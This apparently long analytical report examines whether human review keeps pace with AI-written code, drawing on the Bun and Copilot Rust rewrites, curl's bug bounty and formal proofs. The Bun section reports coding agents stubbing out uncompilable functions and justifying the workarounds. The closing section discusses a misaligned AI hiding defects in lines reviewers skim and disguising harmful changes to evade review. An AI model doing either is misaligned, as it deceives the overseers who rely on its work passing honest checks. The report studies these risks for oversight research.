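It is uncertain whether nine out of 13 developers would still read everything in late 2026. Those in the study used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are far behind the current ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the observation since. Most newer evidence comes from individual developers writing about themselves.

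Willison (2026), who had argued firmly for the boundary, admits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production software. If he asks Claude Code for a routine piece of a web service, with tests and documentation, he expects it to be right. He found this "quite upsetting" and felt guilty. By August he sounded more comfortable, writing that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change.

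He still reads some code. In September, after AI models had helped find subtle security flaws in his data-publishing tool Datasette, he and a colleague spent almost a week fixing them. For most of the flaws, one wrote the tests and the other wrote the fix, so that two people had looked at each fix.

Michels and colleagues cite Peter Steinberger, who in December 2025 described running about a hundred agents at once without stopping to read their code. Two months later, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human-written code. The safeguards he listed were automated, including tests, security reviews and daily searches for crashes. He didn't mention a person reading each change, though his list wasn't meant to be complete.

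These prominent enthusiasts, two of whom work at AI companies, may be unusual. In LeadDev's November survey, 82% still said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code. But the growing volume of code pushes all developers toward reading less of it. Willison imagines a developer going from 200 lines a day to 2,000. If she reads 300 lines an hour, checking a day's code goes from taking 40 minutes to almost seven hours. Huang's result probably still describes experts making small changes to code they know, but it is a poor guide to what professionals do when an agent returns a day's work at once.

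### Which claims the literature supports

Two reviews from 2026 try to establish what researchers know about the results of vibe coding. The more systematic one, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), analysed 266 academic and informal sources published up to 9 September. For each outcome, it counted how many of the better empirical studies pointed in each direction and rated the strength of the evidence, but it rated none of the outcomes Strong.

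| Outcome | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term productivity | 34 | 14 | 4 | 3 | Weak |
| Short-term quality | 13 | 33 | 0 | 15 | Weak |
| Short-term defects | 2 | 9 | 0 | 15 | Weak |
| Long-term maintainability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 | Weak |
| Long-term productivity | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Moderate |
| Long-term quality | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Moderate |

The number of results in each direction is more informative than the ratings, because an outcome is considered contested and rated Weak as soon as one study points each way. Short-term productivity is therefore rated Weak despite 34 positive results and three negative ones, while long-term quality is rated Moderate based on three studies that don't directly contradict each other. The results lean clearly towards faster work in the short term and harder maintenance later, and somewhat less clearly towards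 more defects. The studies do disagree on short-term quality.

The counts are also approximate. When a second researcher classified the directions independently, agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers then resolved their disagreements, and no rating changed.

A larger problem is that few of these studies isolate the effect of not reading the code. Siddeeq and colleagues define vibe coding broadly enough to include developers who review everything, and many of their sources test AI models or tools instead of people. Only 34 of the 87 sources directly about vibe coding measured an outcome, compared with 50 of the 72 on related topics.

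There is better evidence that people skip reviewing code. Of 151 sources that discuss how vibe coding goes wrong, 31 describe code committed with little or no inspection. The review rates the support for this as Strong, meaning that enough independent, credible sources report it happening. The rating does not measure how often this happens, and 69 of the 157 sources on working methods describe tests or other checks as part of the process.

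### What security scans found

The best-documented consequences of not reading the code are security failures. In March 2025 the founder of Enrichlead, a paid web service, boasted that he had built it with Cursor and no handwritten code. Within two days, strangers had found its API keys, the passwords a program uses to reach other services, in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. They could also bypass the paywall, and he soon shut the service down.

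Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar problem in February 2026. Its creator had said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. The security firm Wiz found that its database had no row-level security, the rules that control which records each user can see. This exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens and about 4.75 million records.

Running an app is a bad way to find this kind of flaw. A shop whose database lacks such rules will still show each customer her own orders, so the app will seem to work until someone requests another customer's orders. Reading the code would have helped only if the reader knew the rules should be there.

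Two security firms have looked at larger numbers of apps, according to Michels and colleagues:

- Escape.tech scanned about 1,400 vibe-coded applications in October 2025 and found 2,038 high-impact vulnerabilities and more than 400 exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys.
- RedAccess reported in May 2026 that it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible sites and files made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data.

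These scans don't support the conclusion Michels and colleagues draw from them, that such failures are probably the most common outcome. The 5,000 exposed items are 1.3% of those RedAccess found. Escape.tech's total averages about 1.5 vulnerabilities per app, but the average would be the same if 200 badly made apps had ten each and the other 1,200 had almost none.

Neither scan, as reported, compares these apps with similar handwritten ones, and small businesses were leaking data long before 2025. The firms also couldn't know which makers had read their code, and Netlify hosts plenty of ordinary websites too. Both firms sell security services, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Even so, 5,000 exposures of corporate data is a lot of harm, and it shows that people use these tools for much more than weekend projects.

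### The case for leaving code unread

As in the earlier cost example, the main argument for not reading the code of disposable software is that a check isn't worth much if a defect would do little damage. Willison says that people should go ahead and vibe code a personal tool if its bugs would hurt only them. He has a collection of 244 vibe-coded tools. Reading the code for all of them, at half an hour each, would take him about three working weeks and mainly prevent small annoyances.

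Fowler also thinks vibe coding is ideal for people who can't program and want an application for their own use. Requiring them to read the code would effectively prevent them from building anything. He says the software must stay with its author or a close group who understand and accept the risks, and must not handle sensitive information.

To argue for leaving well-tested production code unread, Willison compares his agents to another team at a large company. If that team provides a service for resizing images, he reads the documentation, tries the service on some images and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. This is a fair point, because nearly all software depends on code that its developers have never read.

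But somebody on the other team has presumably read the image service's code, whereas an agent's code may have had no human reader. Willison himself points out that, unlike a team, Claude Code has no reputation to lose and can't be held accountable. He also worries about the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each time unread code turns out to be fine, he becomes more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't.

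How much tests can replace reading the code depends on where the tests came from. One professional in Chou's videos saw all his tests pass and suspected that the AI had written them to pass. Code is much less likely to pass by accident when the test suite existed before the agent began, as it did for the AI-assisted rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript.

### When a prototype becomes a product

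The strongest objection to vibe coding is that a weekend project can acquire users, and then customers' data, without anyone deciding that it is now a product. Fawzy and colleagues cite a report that a quarter of the startups in Y Combinator's winter 2025 programme had codebases written almost entirely by AI. Those founders may have read the code, but they were not building throwaway projects. No one seems to have measured how often unread prototypes end up in production.

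People who build software without reading the code may be unable to fix it. Fawzy and colleagues describe a "new class of vulnerable software developers" who can build an application but can't debug it, and 11% of their passages about people's experiences involved code breaking down or projects being abandoned. The coder who sent 31 error messages was in this position. When two operations interfered with each other, the coder proposed adding delays, though the usual fix is to make one operation wait for the other to finish. A delay can make such a bug rarer without removing it, which is worse in a way because the program will then pass a quick test.

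Better agents weaken this objection. Today's tools could easily fix many bugs that those of 2025 could not, and the Datasette audit shows that current models can find subtle flaws in existing code. Someone who can't repair her app may increasingly be able to have an agent do it. Fowler replies that unread code tends to become badly organized, which makes it harder for both people and AI models to change. The app's owner also has to know that something needs repair. An agent can add a missing access rule in minutes, but to protect Moltbook's users, somebody had to ask for one before the database was exposed.

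Fawzy and colleagues recommend adding tests, code review and a record of accepted risks before a prototype goes into production. This is sensible advice for a professional, who can go back and read the code she skipped. Someone who can't program needs others to read it, as when one person in Chou's videos asked professional developers to look for security problems. Those developers would be starting with a whole application that nobody had read.

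## Case reports of flooded projects, outages and very large rewrites

Experienced engineers have also begun to merge whole programs that no one has read in full. In May 2026, one replaced more than half a million lines of code in 11 days. Other people are receiving more AI-written material than they can check.

Case reports like these can show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. Publicity also skews which cases we hear about. If 50 companies try to rewrite a large program with agents and five succeed, we will probably hear from the five, especially if they sell the agents. Similarly, a maintainer overwhelmed by bad submissions is more likely to make the news than one who gets three decent ones a week.

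### curl's bug bounty

From April 2019, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme would stop on 31 January 2026. The submissions were security reports, not pull requests, but the burden was similar because a maintainer had to judge each one.

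The senders had used chatbots to look for flaws. In his talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg described long, elaborate reports that named functions that didn't exist or treated ordinary uses of a common C function as security holes. The maintainers checked each claim by hand, and fewer than one in 20 was valid. If each check takes two hours, finding one real flaw takes at least 40 hours of work. Shortly before the program closed, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

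Stenberg had tried milder measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the sender had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned senders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The form's failure is a bad sign for the many projects whose rules depend on contributors being honest about whether they used AI or understood the result.

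Closing the bounty changes the sender's incentive without requiring anyone to detect AI. Suppose a chatbot report takes ten minutes to produce and has a 2% chance of earning $1,000. It is worth $20 to the sender, even though it takes up two hours of the maintainers' time. Without the bounty, it is worth nothing except perhaps some reputation. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blames bounties for giving people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems in bad faith. Stenberg also told his audience that the real problem is people, who will keep sending reports as long as marketers tell them it works. If he is right, ending the payments would reduce the number of these reports but not stop them.

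A complete ban on AI would have kept out good reports as well as bad ones. The blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news site as saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Better AI models should raise the share of good reports, but this may not reduce maintainers' work, because they can close a false report once they have refuted it but still have to fix the flaw when a report is true.

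### Backlogs and outages at companies

The New York Times reported that a financial firm's monthly output of code rose from 25,000 lines to 250,000, and that a million lines were waiting for review. If the firm could still review only 25,000 lines a month, the backlog would grow by 225,000 lines a month and reach a million in about four and a half months. As in the earlier waiting-time model, it would keep growing for as long as code arrived faster than the firm could review it.

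The backlog at least suggests that the firm was still holding code back for review, since approving everything unread would have left no backlog. At 400 lines an hour, reading 250,000 lines a month would take 625 hours, or about four people working full time. A large firm could afford that, but it would need four people who know the code and are willing to review full time.

Other companies have tightened their rules after an outage. One company in Chen and Stratton's interviews, for example, now requires senior approval for AI-generated code. Such a rule gives the review to people more likely to spot a dangerous change, but it can also overload them. Suppose ten developers each open five AI-written pull requests a week and split the reviews equally, so each does five. If only the two senior developers may approve, each has to do 25. They may then have so little time for each change that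 they approve it after only skimming it.

An outage by itself is also weak evidence that AI-written code is riskier. Human-written code causes outages too, and a company that looks for AI involvement after every incident will find more of it as AI writes more of the code. To know whether AI-written changes were riskier, the company would need to compare how often each kind of change causes an outage.

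### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was written mostly in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of crashes and leaks caused by memory-management mistakes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, between 3 and 14 May. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

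The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so the company had a strong incentive to publicize a success. But his account describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

Reading all the code was not feasible. At 400 lines an hour, slightly faster than the developer in the earlier example checked her agent's work, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read 535,000 lines. The table applies the same speed to other large changes. The last column shows how many people would have had to read eight hours every day to finish in the time the agents took.

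| Change | Lines | Hours to read | Time the work took | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, original code | 535,000 | 1,340 | 11 days | 15 |
| Bun, lines added by the pull request | 1,009,000 | 2,520 | 11 days | 29 |
| An internal Anthropic program | 165,000 | 410 | A weekend | 26 |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 2,000 | 14.5 weeks | 2.5 |

These are low estimates, because a careful reviewer of a translation has to read the old code alongside the new. Better tools for viewing changes don't help much. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt its display of code changes so that a reviewer could open and scroll through a pull request of a million lines. Reading it would still take 2,500 hours.

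### What replaced reading every line

Sumner had Claude translate the program as literally as possible and left improvements for later. Each of the 1,448 Zig files became a Rust file with the same structure, so reviewers could judge the new code by whether it did what the old code did. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on the rest.

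The main check was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests that make about 1.4 million checks. When the new version first ran on the team's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner merged the change once all tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

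That last precaution was sensible, because the agents had already got around an earlier check. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. He generally corrected the instructions that had produced bad code instead of repairing the code by hand.

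At least two other copies of Claude reviewed every change before an agent committed it. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to assume it was wrong and find out why. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection a moment later, then immediately freed memory that the library still needed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed the problem. Sumner doesn't say how many such bugs or false alarms the reviewers reported, so we can't compare them with human reviewers.

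Sumner did read some of the code, comparing many passages of Zig and Rust side by side, and he checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. This was closer to spot-checking the code and the review process than to reviewing a pull request. He merged the rest without reading it, which was still unchecked acceptance.

### What got through

By July, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one) and had fixed them all. That is about one regression for every 28,000 lines of the original code. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

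One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. In Bun's Zig code, the expression inside the assertion always ran. Claude replaced it with a Rust equivalent that is left out of the version users receive, along with everything inside it. The expression included a step that registered a file for automatic reloading, so the feature worked in the developers' test builds but broke for some users. A human reviewer could easily have missed this because the two lines look almost identical.

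Another mistake should have been easier to spot. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the translation set the size of each block in the list to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed when some real projects reached that limit. A comment beside the number described it as a placeholder until a later phase. A person reading that line would quite likely have asked whether the later phase had happened. The AI reviewers may have accepted the number as temporary, and none of the tests used enough file names to expose the mistake.

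The two mistakes suggest that full human reading would have caught some of the 19 regressions but not all. It would also have taken at least 1,340 hours, or about 70 hours per regression even if it had caught them all. That's hard to justify for a program whose bugs mostly annoy developers, but it might be worthwhile for software that controls a pacemaker.

Reading only the riskiest code would have taken less time. Rust's compiler can't fully check code inside blocks marked "unsafe", which by July contained about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. One person could read those 27,000 lines in 68 hours, though this wouldn't have found the file-name mistake.

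### Letting users find the rest

The Rust version reached users in stages after the merge. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, began using it on 17 June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Developers could install a preview of Bun itself by July, and the first stable release followed on 20 August, according to the announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026).

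Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, because those parts ran on a huge number of machines. It is weaker evidence for features such as the web development server, where the assertion bug appeared. A staged release also has users do some of the checking, and most Claude Code users presumably did not know they were doing it.

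After the merge, Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up a program that looks for faults by continuously feeding unusual input to Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files. After 100 billion runs, the program had led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed.

Later bug counts are harder to interpret. Sumner says that version 1.4 fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version and introduced 19. But the developers searched for old bugs, whereas they learned of many new ones only when someone ran into them. The 19 also include only bugs from before the stable release. *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), Sumner's release notes from October, lists 166 more fixed issues, but these may include old bugs and faults in new features.

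The rewrite may also have made the project's review problem worse. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, a developer who had moved his own work to Bun, complains about repeated delays to the August release and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. Even at 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,250 hours. In one month, Bun's bot made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of the project's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

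Piirainen wrote as a frustrated user. A bot's commits include many small corrections that never reach the shared code, and open pull requests aren't necessarily waiting for a person. Still, the 11-day port was a single job with a fixed target, and Sumner could watch it closely. He can't give the same attention to a permanent stream of changes that agents propose to each other.

### GitHub's slower rewrite

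GitHub used Copilot to move the Copilot runtime, the software that runs its coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). The rewrite produced over 800,000 lines. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the AI use cost about $120,000 and the work took roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

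Toub's team replaced one component per pull request and published 135 releases along the way. If a release had a problem, the team could look first at the few components that had just changed. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review. Bun's rewrite changed everything at once. Sumner had rejected the gradual approach because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

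GitHub's pace was also much closer to what people can read. Four reviewers working 40-hour weeks could have read all the code in the time it took to write. Yet the 800,000 lines were spread over 128 pull requests, which averaged 6,250 lines and almost 16 hours of reading each. Jovanović, in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), states that no human read all of the code. If Toub had spent all three weeks reading, he would have covered about 48,000 lines, or 6%. His colleagues also reviewed the work, so people probably read more than that, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

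GitHub's post on X credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", although Toub's teammates had reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs. Jovanović admits he used a similar headline for his own video. A manager who believed these accounts might give one engineer a rewrite and assign nobody to review it.

### When the old program is the test

Both rewrites had a working program to imitate. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites especially suitable for agents, because the old program serves as a specification. But it adds that the old program's hidden behaviour is "exactly what agents miss". For example, a shop's old program might have an unwritten rule that orders of exactly 100 kroner ship free. A new version could pass every test and still charge those customers postage.

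One remedy is for the shop to run last year's orders through both programs and investigate every difference in price. This finds undocumented rules without anyone having to think of them first. It can't find a rule that none of those orders triggered, and it treats the old program's mistakes as correct.

Anthropic checked a new Rust version of its Messages API, the service through which customers' programs reach Claude, against the old version. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Confirming that it matched the old one was harder, because customers often rely on quirks that no test covers. Teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. In an earlier project at the company, Mike Krieger used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Anthropic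 says the work went through eight checkpoints, three rounds of AI review and a final comparison with the original.

Many organizations have old programs that are harder to check than these. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month. He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of several million lines within months, and worries that board members in government and finance will believe it.

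Sumner has since produced a million lines in 11 days, beating the advertised rate, so code can clearly be written that fast. But Bun had an exceptional test suite, and its creator worked on the rewrite. An old benefits or banking system may have few tests and nobody left who remembers why it works as it does. Comparing its outputs with a new version's would help there too, if the organization can replay realistic cases and has people who can tell which differences matter.

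New features have no old version to compare them with. OpenAI describes agents that read a product's logs and performance data, fix what looks wrong, restart the program, try it out as a user would and repeat. A single run can last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep. Such an agent can find crashes and slow pages by itself, but it may never detect that it misunderstood the task.

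## Whether software is the easiest delegated work to check

People also delegate contracts, research summaries and financial forecasts to AI. One argument for applying the evidence from software to that work runs as follows:

1. Software has cheap automated tests, changes that a team can undo, trained reviewers and quick feedback.
2. Most other delegated work has less of these.
3. So if checking falls behind in software, it will fall further behind elsewhere.

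The postage fix is easier to check than an apartment lease that an AI drafts. The developer can test the price of a parcel to Oslo in a second and undo the change in minutes, but the landlord can't run the lease to see whether it works, and may discover a bad clause only when a tenant disputes it three years later.

The argument works in only one direction. If checking keeps up in software, these advantages may be the reason, and we could then infer little about whether it keeps up for leases.

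### How much a passed test is worth

METR (2026) had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches by AI agents built on five models. The agents had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. An issue counts as solved if the patch passes tests based on the project's own fix, and 265 of the patches had passed. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

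The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of those. METR therefore divides each model's rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

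Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests rarely check. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue, which tests are supposed to catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of these basic failures among its passing patches.

The study probably makes agents look worse than they are in practice. Each agent had one attempt, while a developer can usually revise a patch after a reviewer objects. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current agents may do much better. But the tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines, and a larger change has more behaviour that the tests might miss.

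Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. METR also showed the maintainers patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one of those issues. Failure isn't always this reliable. OpenAI points out that a test written for one particular change can reject other correct solutions, but people had screened this benchmark to remove such tests.

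In METR's study, the projects' developers wrote the tests. An agent that writes its own tests can repeat its mistakes in them. Suppose a shop asks for free postage on orders over 500 kroner, meaning the price after discounts. The agent takes it to mean the price before discounts, and writes both the code and a test that way. In the test, a 520-kroner order with a 50-kroner discount ships free. The test passes, and the shop wrongly covers the postage on every such order.

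If an agent misreads one task in 20, tests it writes from the same misreading catch none of those errors. If someone else writes the tests and independently misreads one task in 20, both will misread only one task in 400, and they may not misread it in the same way. A second agent could write the tests, but this helps less if the request is ambiguous or both models tend to misread it alike. An agent's own tests can still find code that doesn't do what the agent intended.

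Tests remain an advantage of software. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime depended on them, and nothing comparable exists for checking a lease. But the strongest argument that software is the easiest delegated work to check needs better evidence than a passed test, especially when the agent wrote the test.

### Undoing mistakes and finding them

Reverting a commit restores the old code but doesn't undo everything the new code did. If the postage bug overcharged 3,000 customers, the shop still owes them refunds. If it published their addresses, nobody can make them private again. An unsigned lease, by contrast, is as easy to change as a draft pull request. Whether someone can undo a mistake often depends less on the kind of work than on whether anyone has acted on it yet.

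Software has many trained reviewers, but they disagree and miss things. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about a third of the human-written patches their projects had accepted. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source code. Decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing (automated testing that feeds a program unusual input) had missed them.

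Feedback can therefore be slow in software too. A security hole can go unnoticed for decades, although a crash on the checkout page may show up within minutes. Software probably still gets faster feedback than leases do, mainly about faults that users can see.

The same discoveries also suggest that AI can help check code. After Anthropic used a later model, Mythos Preview, to search open-source projects, security experts assessed 1,752 of the flaws it had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real, though some were less severe than the model had estimated. By contrast, most of the chatbot reports sent to curl were false. An AI reviewer as accurate as Mythos Preview helps a team check more code, although people still have to fix the flaws it finds.

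### Proof instead of reading

For some software, a machine-checked proof can replace reading the code. A developer precisely states a property, such as that the program won't crash on any input, and an AI writes a proof that the code has it. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies every step against fixed logical rules. Unlike ordinary tests, which try particular inputs, a proof covers every input to which the stated property applies.

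Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that, in theory, once the statement being proved is correct, the contents of the proof don't matter as long as it exists. Writing proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Langley cites the team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, who spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. AI removes much of that work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs however convincing they look.

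On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 42,500 hours to read it, or more than 20 years of full-time work. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), says that one checker accepted the proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

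The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they confirmed:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles.
- Its final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

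Computers did most of this, but people had to judge whether the statement was correct. If Claude had written its own definition of the function in the hypothesis and got it wrong, a valid proof could have established something else. But the statement was short, and experts had already vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described its formalization the year before.

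Having a proof also doesn't mean anyone understands why it works. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, noted three days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. That may change soon. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the original and then a shortened, 76,000-line version from 25 November, which would take about 190 hours to read.

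### Choosing what to prove

Anthropic and another company, Theorem, have applied formal verification to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

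The proofs show that programs built from these libraries won't crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks, for any input under 64 MB. They cover 239 starting points in the code and assume a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux. The properties came from existing fuzz tests, so people had already decided much of what to prove.

These guarantees are valuable, but they don't establish that the libraries give correct answers. For example, a postage function can charge Norwegians double without crashing. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that someone has proved. Keles also argues that the parts of a program closest to its users, such as screens and menus, have no single definition of correctness to prove. Most programs also combine verified and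 unverified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes projects where the large verified parts stayed free of bugs, but bugs kept appearing in the surrounding code, where manual review and testing often found them.

An AI can also get the property wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model specified that x was a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

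Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers need experts.

A person must therefore still check the property, though checking only that saves more work in some cases than in others. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts checked a short definition instead of 17 million lines. For an online shop, a full statement of the right price, with every discount, exemption and tax rule, might be nearly as hard to check as the program.

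People can fall behind on these checks too. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that proposed the four checks later used on the Riemann proof, says nobody had yet applied them systematically to those papers.

Software isn't the easiest work to check, because pure mathematics is often easier. People usually agree on what a conjecture says before anyone proves it. Formal proof does make software look even easier to check than leases, since no program can prove that a lease is fair. Where someone can state precisely what the code must do, proof also makes it less certain that checking will fall behind in software.

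### From software to other work

Even if each piece of software is easier to check, software teams may have far more new work to check than anyone else. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that code review kept up only while senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it.

Suppose a software team reviews 40 code changes a week at half an hour each, and a law firm reviews 20 contracts a week at two hours each. Coding agents then triple the number of changes, while AI increases the number of contracts by a fifth. The software team's weekly review time rises from 20 hours to 60, and the law firm's from 40 to 48. The software team has the worse problem, even though a contract takes four times as long to check as a code change.

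The law firm may lose that advantage, because AI can draft contracts quickly too. If the number of contracts also tripled, the firm would need 80 more hours a week, twice the software team's increase. So the best-case argument is more convincing for fields where AI output grows as much as it has in software. Demirer and colleagues, who found that much more code led to only slightly more releases, warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

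Software is also unusual because much of it hardly matters. Osmani says that how much review a change needs depends on what happens if it breaks, how long the code will last and how many people have to understand it. People were therefore right not to read some of the unread code in the statistics. A hospital that left the same share of AI-written treatment plans unread would be taking a much greater risk, so it might check more of them, even though each takes longer to check.

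The argument also assumes that good tests and trained reviewers help a team cope with more code. Osmani cites data from Faros showing that teams with mature engineering practices had as much trouble as other teams when their use of AI grew. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because mature teams may have been working on harder software. But if the finding holds up, software's advantages may matter less than the volume of work to check.

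The argument is therefore a reasonable warning about work with similar stakes and a similar increase in volume, but we can't use it to predict which field will fall behind first.

### Honest mistakes and concealed defects

Nearly all the evidence on code review concerns honest mistakes, such as a misunderstood request or a forgotten access rule. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend, might add a defect deliberately and hide it. The trials, repository studies and company records don't measure whether ordinary review would catch such a defect.

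The rate at which reviewers catch honest mistakes could greatly overstate how often they catch deliberately hidden ones. Suppose a reviewer closely reads 60% of the lines in a large change and catches every defect there. If mistakes are spread evenly through the code, she catches 60% of them. But an agent that could predict which lines she skims could hide its defects there, and she would catch none of them. A second reviewer would help only if they skimmed different lines.

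Records of bug fixes, reverts and outages include only defects that somebody noticed, so a well-hidden one might not appear in them for years. Meta's RADAR system sends only risky changes to people, and it has a low incident rate because changes that look safe usually are. Rules like these could fail in a new way if an agent trying to avoid human review disguised a harmful change as the removal of unused code.

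The closest evidence, from experiments with planted problems, is discouraging. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, few testers refused an openly dangerous command, and a disguised one would presumably have been harder to spot. A more relevant experiment would have a model hide flaws in otherwise useful changes, then compare how often reviewers with a normal workload catch these flaws and accidental ones of similar severity.

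AI reviewers have found many old vulnerabilities, so they might do better than people. But most of those vulnerabilities were introduced by accident, and a misaligned model reviewing its own work might not report what it had hidden.

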